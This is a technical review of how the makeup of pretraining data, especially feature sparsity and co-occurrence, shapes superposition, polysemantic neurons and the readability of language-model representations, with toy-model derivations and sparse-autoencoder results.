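# How the composition of pretraining data affects the interpretability of learned representations

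## What makes a representation interpretable, and which properties of data might matter

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training a large language model. It adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network predicts each next word or word-fragment well across a very large body of text, the corpus. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should form or where it should store them. Interpretability researchers try to find this out afterwards by examining the network's internal states and working out what they encode. This is sometimes easy but often hard, depending partly on the network's architecture and size. The corpus may also matter, since it determines how often each concept appears, which concepts appear together, how varied their contexts are, how simple the text is, and in what order it comes. How much these properties affect interpretability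 is a fairly practical question, because developers could, in principle, choose a different corpus.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers per token, which can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. These activations are the model's representation of the token at that layer.

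In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of the list of activations at a place where an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis, because the activation function distinguishes the individual axes from other directions and makes training somewhat more likely to align concepts with them. The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no privileged basis. It is a running total to which every layer adds its output, and rotating its axes while adjusting the surrounding weights to match would not change the network's behavior.

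A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Beyond that the definition is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues weigh three candidates (any function of the input, any property people can understand, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron), lean towards the last and admit that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask for more: a feature must predict the presence of a concept and must also affect the network's behaviour. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction. The activation vector h is then roughly a sum,

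h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ its strength on the input at hand. This is an approximation. It works for many concepts and fails for some: days and months, for instance, lie on circles within two-dimensional planes, in results that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes two features, "this is French" and "this is program code". Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), and a French comment inside a program has both. The table gives the activations of the two neurons under three layouts. The last column is the inner product of the two feature directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular.

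| Layout | French only | Code only | Both | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the neurons | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) | 0 |
| Overlapping | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |

In the aligned layout, a person can detect French by watching the first neuron. After the rotation, neither neuron responds only to French, because the first rises for French and falls for code, and the second gives 0.71 for either. The rotation destroys no information, though, since multiplying the activations by the French direction (0.71, 0.71) and adding the products still gives 1 when the text is French and 0 when it isn't.

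In the overlapping layout, the same readout along the French direction gives 0.6 for code that contains no French, and 1.6 when both features are present. This contamination is called interference. Someone who knows both directions can still cancel it with the weights (1, −0.75), which return exactly 1 when French is present and 0 otherwise. But if a third feature shared the same two dimensions, no set of linear weights could cancel every overlap at once.

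So a representation can be readable at the level of neurons, which is true only of the aligned layout, or at the level of directions, which is true of all three once someone has found the right ones. Circuit-level interpretability concerns the computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose links carry information between them. A person who can read a circuit can explain how the network gets from one feature to another and on to its output. Readable directions don't guarantee this, because someone can know that a layer encodes "French" and "code" without knowing what the next layer does with either. A change of data could well improve interpretability at one level without changing it at the others.

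Readability also depends on what the reader knows. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and inspects a direction that tracks entropy. The activation rises when a system is warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, so the researcher dismisses the direction as a mixture of unrelated things.

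### Superposition and polysemanticity

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The definition depends heavily on what counts as unrelated. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) classify some neurons, such as one for knives, forks and spoons, as "faceted" rather than polysemantic, but concede that the line between the two is subjective for now.

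Superposition means that a layer as a whole stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. This works well when features are rarely active together, because interference then seldom does harm. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-part test for superposition. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to within a stated error. The overlapping layout in the table passes this test with only two features in two dimensions, although it would need a third feature to count as superposition in the more common usage.

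Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. The rotated layout has polysemantic neurons without any superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds an example from arithmetic. A small ReLU network can multiply x by y by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and taking the difference. Its neurons then respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network doesn't need to represent more features than it has neurons.

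Bricken and colleagues give probably the most telling example, because it uses the objective on which language models train. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. The same team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still did not get cleanly interpretable neurons.

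The converse, that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, holds only with qualifications. If a layer has neurons and holds more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. But superposition also occurs in word embeddings and other spaces without a privileged basis, which have no neurons in the relevant sense. Even in a layer with neurons, superposition need not affect all of them: monosemantic and polysemantic neurons both form in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The overlapping features may also be related. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of the words that occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text, and found that it places "December" where it helps reconstruct "Christmas". A neuron shared only by features related in this way would be faceted at worst.

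The literature uses "monosemantic" loosely enough that readers need to check each paper's definition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, note that neurons can be polysemantic even when features are at right angles to each other, but they use "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition". A result stated in those terms is about feature directions and does not show whether individual neurons are monosemantic.

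### What the measures can show

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher labels a set of inputs, for example as French or not French, records the network's activations on them, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of those activations. High accuracy on new inputs means that the activations contain the information and that a linear classifier can extract it.

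A probe can succeed even when no neuron is monosemantic, and it would score perfectly on all three layouts in the table. Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They probed for over 100 features in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, restricting each probe to a handful of neurons. For compound terms such as "social security", they found single neurons that distinguished the compound from its separate words almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. However, the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

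A probe may find a feature that the network never uses, and failing to find a feature doesn't prove it is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two features share one dimension. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost completely when the features are rare.

Probes need labels, so they find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers evaluate it by its reconstruction error, the distance between the original and reconstructed activations, and its sparsity, usually the average number of directions used per token. Bricken and colleagues fitted SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation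 vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Good scores on both measures show that a compact description of the activations exists, but not that the network computes with the dictionary's directions. The team could find no single score that tracked quality, so they relied on several measures, including reading the features by eye.

One way to measure interpretability is to test how well a short description of a neuron or direction predicts its activity. A person or a language model writes the description after looking at inputs on which the neuron or direction is active. Neurons score poorly on this measure. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an exercise in which GPT-4 described the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and its short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. These scores measure how recognisable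 the inputs that activate a neuron are, but not how the neuron affects later computation.

That requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes a neuron or a direction, typically by setting its activity to zero, to see what gets worse. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or holds it at a high value, to see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues applied most of these tests to one SAE direction. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this direction was active. That share rose to 98 percent where the direction was strongly active and fell to 25 percent where it was barely active. Ablating the direction made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. Holding it at its maximum after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" changed the model's continuations in the way an Arabic-script feature should. The neuron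 whose activity matched the direction best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

Interventions also measure the size of the effect, which can be small even when a neuron is very easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to detect French and little else. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

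Shi and colleagues arrange such evidence on a scale of six claims, from "some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations" up to "the account predicts the network's behaviour under changes it was never fitted to". Probes support claims near the bottom of the scale, while most claims people want to make about interpretable models are near the top.

### The properties of data, and the question

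"Data composition" covers several things that can vary separately, at least on paper.

- Frequency is how often a concept appears in the corpus as a whole, like the 0.13 percent for Arabic script.
- Sparsity is how rarely a feature is active on any given input, and hence how few features are active at once. Doubling the Arabic and removing as much Hebrew changes two frequencies and leaves the overall sparsity about where it was.
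- Correlation is which concepts appear together. Two corpora can contain "December" and "Christmas" equally often, and only one of them may put the two words in the same passages.
- Coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur at all. With three colours and three shapes there are nine combinations, and a corpus can show each colour and each shape equally often while including only six. The variety of wordings and contexts around a single concept is a close relative.
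- Text complexity takes in vocabulary, sentence structure and range of subjects.
- Order is the sequence in which the network meets the material. Two training runs can use exactly the same documents and differ in nothing else.

In practice, these properties of data change together. Replacing encyclopedia articles with children's stories makes the text less complex, but it also makes the remaining words more frequent and changes which words occur together, so a difference between networks trained on the two datasets would have several possible causes.

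Researchers can then test the effect of one of these properties by training the same architecture on two corpora that differ in it, with the same objective and the same amount of computation. They can apply the same measures to both networks and check whether the results differ by more than they would between two runs on one corpus.

Each condition holds fixed something that can affect readability by itself. Chaudhari and colleagues compared ordinary toy networks with mixtures of experts, which send each input to a few of several subnetworks, and found less superposition in the mixtures at equal total size. The one-neuron example above depends on the loss function, and Bricken and colleagues note that the polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may do equally well under mean squared error. Gurnee and colleagues report that larger models represent features with fewer neurons on average, though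 part-of-speech features hardly changed. In a wider version of Prieto and colleagues' network, clusters of related words faded, but adding weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, brought them back. As for the comparison between runs, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point, and the closest match to the Arabic-script direction had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. That is high, but it is for a single feature from a hand-picked set. An SAE is also fitted to activations on some body of text, so a new corpus can change the SAE as well as the network.

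Few experiments meet all these conditions, since each comparison requires retraining a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes close on a narrower problem, using models deliberately trained to have a behavioural quirk. Changing how the training data were generated shifted interpretability substantially, even with the quirk, the training method and the strength of the behaviour held constant. Earlier work had found that diluting the quirk-related data with unrelated text reliably made the quirk harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that this was not always true once the models were matched for strength, so that control matters.

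## Sparse features and the pressure to share dimensions

Very small networks trained on artificial data avoid most of these difficulties. The researcher writes the data and so knows every feature in it, and training takes so little compute that it can be repeated thousands of times. One such network, the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides much of the reason to expect data to affect readability. In this model, a researcher can change how sparse the features are while keeping everything else about the network fixed.

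### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space, and Wᵀ reads the feature back along the same direction. The biases b are adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researcher sets:

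L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

After training, a column with length close to zero means the network has dropped the feature, and a column with length about 1 means the network has stored it. A stored feature either has its own dimension, with its column at right angles to every other column, or is in superposition, with its column overlapping some of the others.

Without the ReLU, superposition never appears. The loss then behaves like the sum of two terms:

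Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second term, interference, rises as their directions overlap. In this linear case, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile, so the network keeps only the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. Suppose one feature is active, and a second, inactive feature points partly the opposite way. The readout for the second feature is negative, so the ReLU replaces it with zero, which is the correct value. This works only while a single feature is active, but in very sparse data almost every input with any active features has just one. Sparsity therefore reduces the error caused by overlap without removing the benefit of storing another feature.

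Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

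### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and a single dimension to represent them. Each feature is active independently with probability p = 1 − S.

One solution represents the two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and zero bias. The layer's value is x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both readouts are exact. If both are active, for example at 0.8 and 0.3, the readouts are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors average 1/3 in total. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

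The other solution stores one feature perfectly and always predicts the mean, p/2, for the second. Its loss is the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, sharing a dimension gives a loss of 0.0033, while storing only one feature gives a loss of 0.0308, about nine times as much. At p = 1, when both features are always active, sharing gives a loss of 0.333 and storing one gives only 0.083. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and sharing gives the lower loss below that.

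This calculation compares only two solutions, but a trained network can settle on other weights and biases, some of which do better. For example, a small positive bias reduces the error from sharing because it offsets part of the drop in each readout when both features are active. So 4/7 only approximates the point at which a trained network would switch.

The third outcome can occur when the two features differ in importance. In the table, p is fixed at 0.3 and the first feature's importance at 1, while the second feature's importance varies.

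| Importance of second feature | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping the second | Cost of dropping the first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.078 | Drop the second |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.078 | Share |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.775 | 0.078 | Second gets the dimension |

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three regions across a hundredfold range of importance and a wide range of sparsity, first by calculating the loss of each of the three solutions and then by training ten networks at each point. Both maps show sharp boundaries. As the data change, the loss of each solution changes smoothly, but the solution with the lowest loss switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. If anything similar happens in language models, gradually changing the corpus could have no visible effect on readability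 over a wide range and then a large effect over a narrow one.

### How the directions arrange themselves

With more features, the shared directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues calculate the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies by dividing the feature's squared length by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with its direction, including its own. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these fractions cluster at a few values.

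| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes, called polytopes, arise because the problem resembles the physics problem of placing mutually repelling charges on a sphere. A large network combines many small polytopes in separate, perpendicular subspaces, and features in different subspaces don't interfere. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspected that such neat structure was at least partly specific to the toy model.

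All of these features were equally rare, and making one rarer than the others has a different effect. One experiment started from a pentagon in which each feature was active 5 percent of the time, then made one feature rarer. The neighbouring features spread into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs formed by the other four features, and the network dropped the rare one. Sparsity across all features lets a network store more of them, but a feature that is much rarer than the others may not be stored at all. The features in this experiment were also independent, and features that tend to occur together are arranged differently.

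### From directions to neurons

The compressed layer has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis and the results so far do not concern individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each sparsity level. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active 20 to 50 percent of the time, three neurons were still monosemantic and the other two encoded three features between them in a kind of binary code. When they were active 5 to 8 percent of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic.

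The readable networks represented only five of the ten features, one for each monosemantic neuron. This matters for any plan to make a model more readable by training it on denser data, since denser data in the toy model produced monosemantic neurons by making the network leave out features.

One weakness of this experiment is that the network doesn't need the added ReLU and bypasses it where possible. A second experiment fixed this by having the network compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons remained monosemantic when features were active 30 percent of the time. A few were slightly polysemantic at 10 percent, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1 percent. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations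 come almost entirely from its main feature, so anyone who inspects only those will think the neuron is more monosemantic than it is.

A real network, the image classifier InceptionV1, provides some indirect support. Its share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

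### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the three outcomes by treating dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

which is the same fraction of a dimension as in the table of polytopes, written differently. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

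At the best allocation of this budget, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a dimension to itself if extra capacity beyond that full dimension would still reduce the loss by more than λ, and it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than λ.

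Whether features share at all depends on how the gains change as capacity grows. If each addition helps less than the one before, splitting dimensions between features is efficient. If each helps more, the best allocation is all or nothing. The data decide which of these holds, as Scherlis and colleagues show exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢxᵢ², with fewer squaring units than there are features. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. The relevant property is then the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A feature shares dimensions when its importance vᵢ satisfies

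2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

When the kurtosis k is 3 or less, every feature is either dropped or gets a whole dimension, whatever the value of vᵢ. A normal distribution has k = 3.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis k is 9/(5p), and sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6. At p = 0.2, k is 9, and the upper end of the sharing range is 4 times the lower end. At p = 0.02, k is 90, and the ratio is about 44. So as data become sparser, features of increasingly unequal importance share dimensions. Kurtosis also depends on the sizes of the values, so a feature that is always present but occasionally extreme can share dimensions too.

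In this model, scaling gives a rarer feature larger values when it appears, so its variance stays the same. A concept that becomes rarer in real text is not scaled up this way, so it contributes less to the total loss. It then interferes less with other concepts, but storing it also reduces the loss by less.

The data don't fully determine how features share dimensions. The sum-of-squares network places all its shared features in one large block, where each can interfere with many others, while the network of Elhage and colleagues forms many small blocks. With small blocks, the axes can be chosen so that each neuron mixes only a few features, rather than the many that every neuron mixes in a large block. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference in block size to the design of the networks and what they have to compute.

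### A spectral account of the shapes

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes these blocks without analyzing features in pairs. It uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which it calls the frame operator. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue span an eigenspace.

Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails are an opposite pair along the remaining axis. F stretches every direction in the plane by 3/2 and every direction along the axis by 2. Inverting these eigenvalues gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies, which is 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. Relabeling the features or rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the eigenvalues, but relabeling can make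 the two groups hard to see in a table of pairwise overlaps.

The main theorem is that if a network uses its entire capacity, so that the Cᵢ add up to exactly m, each feature lies within a single eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are then at right angles and don't interfere. Those within one eigenspace form a tight frame, which means they cover its directions evenly. Every shape in the table of polytopes is a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved much the same result in terms of blocks. Ivanov and colleagues add a way to classify the shapes by their symmetries, a measure of how far a feature spreads across eigenspaces, and evidence that trained networks come close to meeting the theorem's condition. The total capacity in use was close to m in all 3,200 of their training runs, which had 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99.

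The fit was loosest at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces. This is awkward, since many features in language are probably very sparse. Ivanov and colleagues also verified only in toy models that networks use their full capacity. Their matrix calculations work for any weights, but in the toy model each column of W is known to be a feature, which isn't generally true of a weight matrix in a language model.

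### Polysemantic neurons when there is plenty of room

In the cases so far, neurons became polysemantic because the network had more features than dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) shows that this can also happen when there are more than enough neurons for the features, because of the random initial weights.

The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the simplest case. The network resembles the toy model, but it has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the total activation of the hidden layer. Each input contains exactly one active feature. The reconstruction error pushes a feature's weights up in proportion to their size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one it happened to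 be most strongly connected to at the start.

In a model with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same strongest neuron. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. Half the time the signs are opposite, and the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both features stay and the neuron is polysemantic. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest size and about 4 at the largest, even though the largest has 16 neurons for every feature. Reducing the expected number to one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

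This limits what changing the corpus can achieve, because some of the mixing depends on the starting weights and on training details such as the penalty. Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests intervening in training instead, by copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy, and training further in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the features. It doesn't report a test of this method.

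The data still play some part. A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together, and predicted that the polysemantic neurons would largely disappear if features were sometimes active at once. One of the researchers agreed about the assumption but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. The worked example suggests that both are partly right. Putting two features in opposite directions on one neuron adds p²/3 to the loss, and using a spare neuron avoids this, so there is some pressure to separate them. But the pressure is weak for rare features. At p = 0.001, sharing a neuron adds about a thousandth of the loss that comes from leaving out one of the features altogether.

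Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, which Barez and colleagues still treat as a hypothesis in large language models. They note that finding interpretable features with an SAE doesn't confirm superposition, since SAEs can find such features without it. Language adds a complication that the toy models lack, because one word can have several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron active for both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank". They compared pairs that share a word but not a meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not a word. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the neurons consistently overlapped more for the shared word, so some of the overlap that standard measures attribute to superposition is a response to spelling.

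### Why sparsity also makes features recoverable

Sparsity makes individual neurons less readable because it allows feature directions to overlap. But it also makes it possible to work out which of those directions are in use at any moment, and SAEs depend on this to find readable features.

For example, suppose the layer that stores the pair of features in one dimension holds the number 0.5. This could mean that the first feature is active at 0.5 and the second is absent, or that they are at 0.8 and 0.3, or at 1 and 0.5, or at any of infinitely many other combinations. A decoder that always chooses the explanation with the fewest active features picks the first. When the number is not zero, this choice is correct with probability (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is 95 percent at p = 0.1, 67 percent at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 1. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from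 few measurements, extends the same reasoning to many dimensions.

An SAE has a harder task because it must find the directions as well as read them. Sparsity helps here too. In the pentagon of five features, each active 5 percent of the time, 90 percent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If the activations are plotted on a plane, most of them fall on five rays from the centre, one in the direction of each feature. If each feature were active half the time, only 16 percent of the inputs with any active feature would have exactly one, and most of the points would fall between the rays.

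SAEs of this kind work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. SAE training penalises activity, which lowers this count, so the count doesn't measure how sparse the model's own features are. The rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary needed to find it. An SAE also leaves the network itself unchanged. Its directions are "virtual neurons", as Elhage and colleagues had noted in advance, and someone still has to relate them to the parts of the network that do the computing.

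The SAE can also mix concepts itself. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study an SAE that has fewer units than there are concepts and can use only a few units at once. They assume that the concepts lie at right angles, so any mixing comes from the SAE, not the network. One case has three concepts, A, B and C, and two units. The SAE can represent B and C separately and ignore A, or it can use one unit for both A and B and the other for C. The combined unit gives lower error whenever B occurs more often with A than without it. If the concepts are independent and each occurs with probability p, this requires p to be above one half, so sparsity also discourages mixing in the SAE. But concepts in real text are not independent, and two that nearly always appear together can end up sharing a unit even if both are rare.

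## Which concepts occur together, and over what ranges

In most of the toy networks above, each feature is active or inactive regardless of the others. Words in real text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is much more likely than average to mention December. With such correlations, interference can improve the readout of a feature instead of corrupting it. The range of combinations in which two variables occur also matters, because it can determine whether a neuron encodes one or both.

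### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues study correlations in a setting they call bag-of-words superposition. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, dropped very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They made about 1.6 million of these lists and trained the toy model's ReLU autoencoder to compress and rebuild them. They therefore know every feature, as in the toy model, but the correlations come from real text.

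The rebuilt value of word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from the other words in the passage. When features are sparse and independent, the interference is only noise, and the network filters it out as in the toy model, with |Wᵢ|² near 1.

Suppose instead that two words always occur together and the layer has one dimension for both. With W = (0.71, 0.71), each word's vector has a squared length of 0.5, and the inner product of the two vectors is also 0.5. When the words are present, each readout gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from interference by the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. When the words are absent, both readouts are 0.

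The general case is easiest to see without the ReLU, with each word's value measured from its average. The best linear network then projects the data onto its m principal components, which are the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If εᵢ is the remaining error, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, rearranging the formula gives

interference on word i = (1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ − εᵢ

The covariance matrix shows how strongly each pair of words varies together. If its rank is at most m, the data vary in no more than m directions and the error is zero. The interference then equals the part of xᵢ missing from the signal. Real text is only approximately low-rank. A modest number of directions account for most of the variance, and many others account for a little each. This remaining variance is the error, and it can still cause false readings, which the ReLU and a negative bias help suppress.

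The projection also needs much smaller weights. Its squared lengths |Wᵢ|² add up to m, the number of dimensions, whereas filtering needs a squared length of about 1 for every word the network stores. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the projection's squared length averages 0.1 per word, so most of a typical correct readout would come from the other words. Weight decay therefore favours the projection.

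### Clusters and circles

Whether a network exploits correlations in this way depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues first tested twelve artificial features that resemble the months, each tending to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in the opposite pairs seen in the toy model, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. The data had the same circular correlations in every case, but only the networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced them in their weights.

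Width has a similar effect in the Wikipedia networks. At 200 dimensions, words of one kind, such as verbs or sports terms, form distinct clusters, and the science cluster has separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. As the first section noted, these clusters fade in a wider network (here 800 dimensions) unless training includes weight decay. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from two-dimensional maps of the word directions. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, but three mapping methods gave similar pictures.

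In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months form a circle in calendar order. The word lists have the same structure, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder recovers 98 percent of the variance of the months, even though no two of their directions are perpendicular. Each month is a one-dimensional feature here by construction, so the circles in language models don't necessarily contradict the linear representation hypothesis. As the layer widens, the directions of the months become closer to perpendicular and the circle disappears. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, keep their order at greater widths.

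Interference also makes it harder to say what a direction encodes. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely recovers it. In real passages, the network recovers more than half of the word's variance because correlated words add to the readout. This interference improves the result in 81 percent of the validation passages that contain "Beatles". Someone who found the direction could name it correctly and still be wrong about what makes it active. A word's position can also mislead, because words for which the network recovers less than 30 percent of the variance still lie in sensible clusters. Their positions reflect which words they usually occur with, even though the network can't reliably detect them.

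A linear probe would miss many words that the network does recover. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder.

### From word counts to language models

Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far in a passage. That is close to the autoencoder's task of rebuilding a list of words, which is much simpler than predicting text, so the experiment shows little about ordinary language models.

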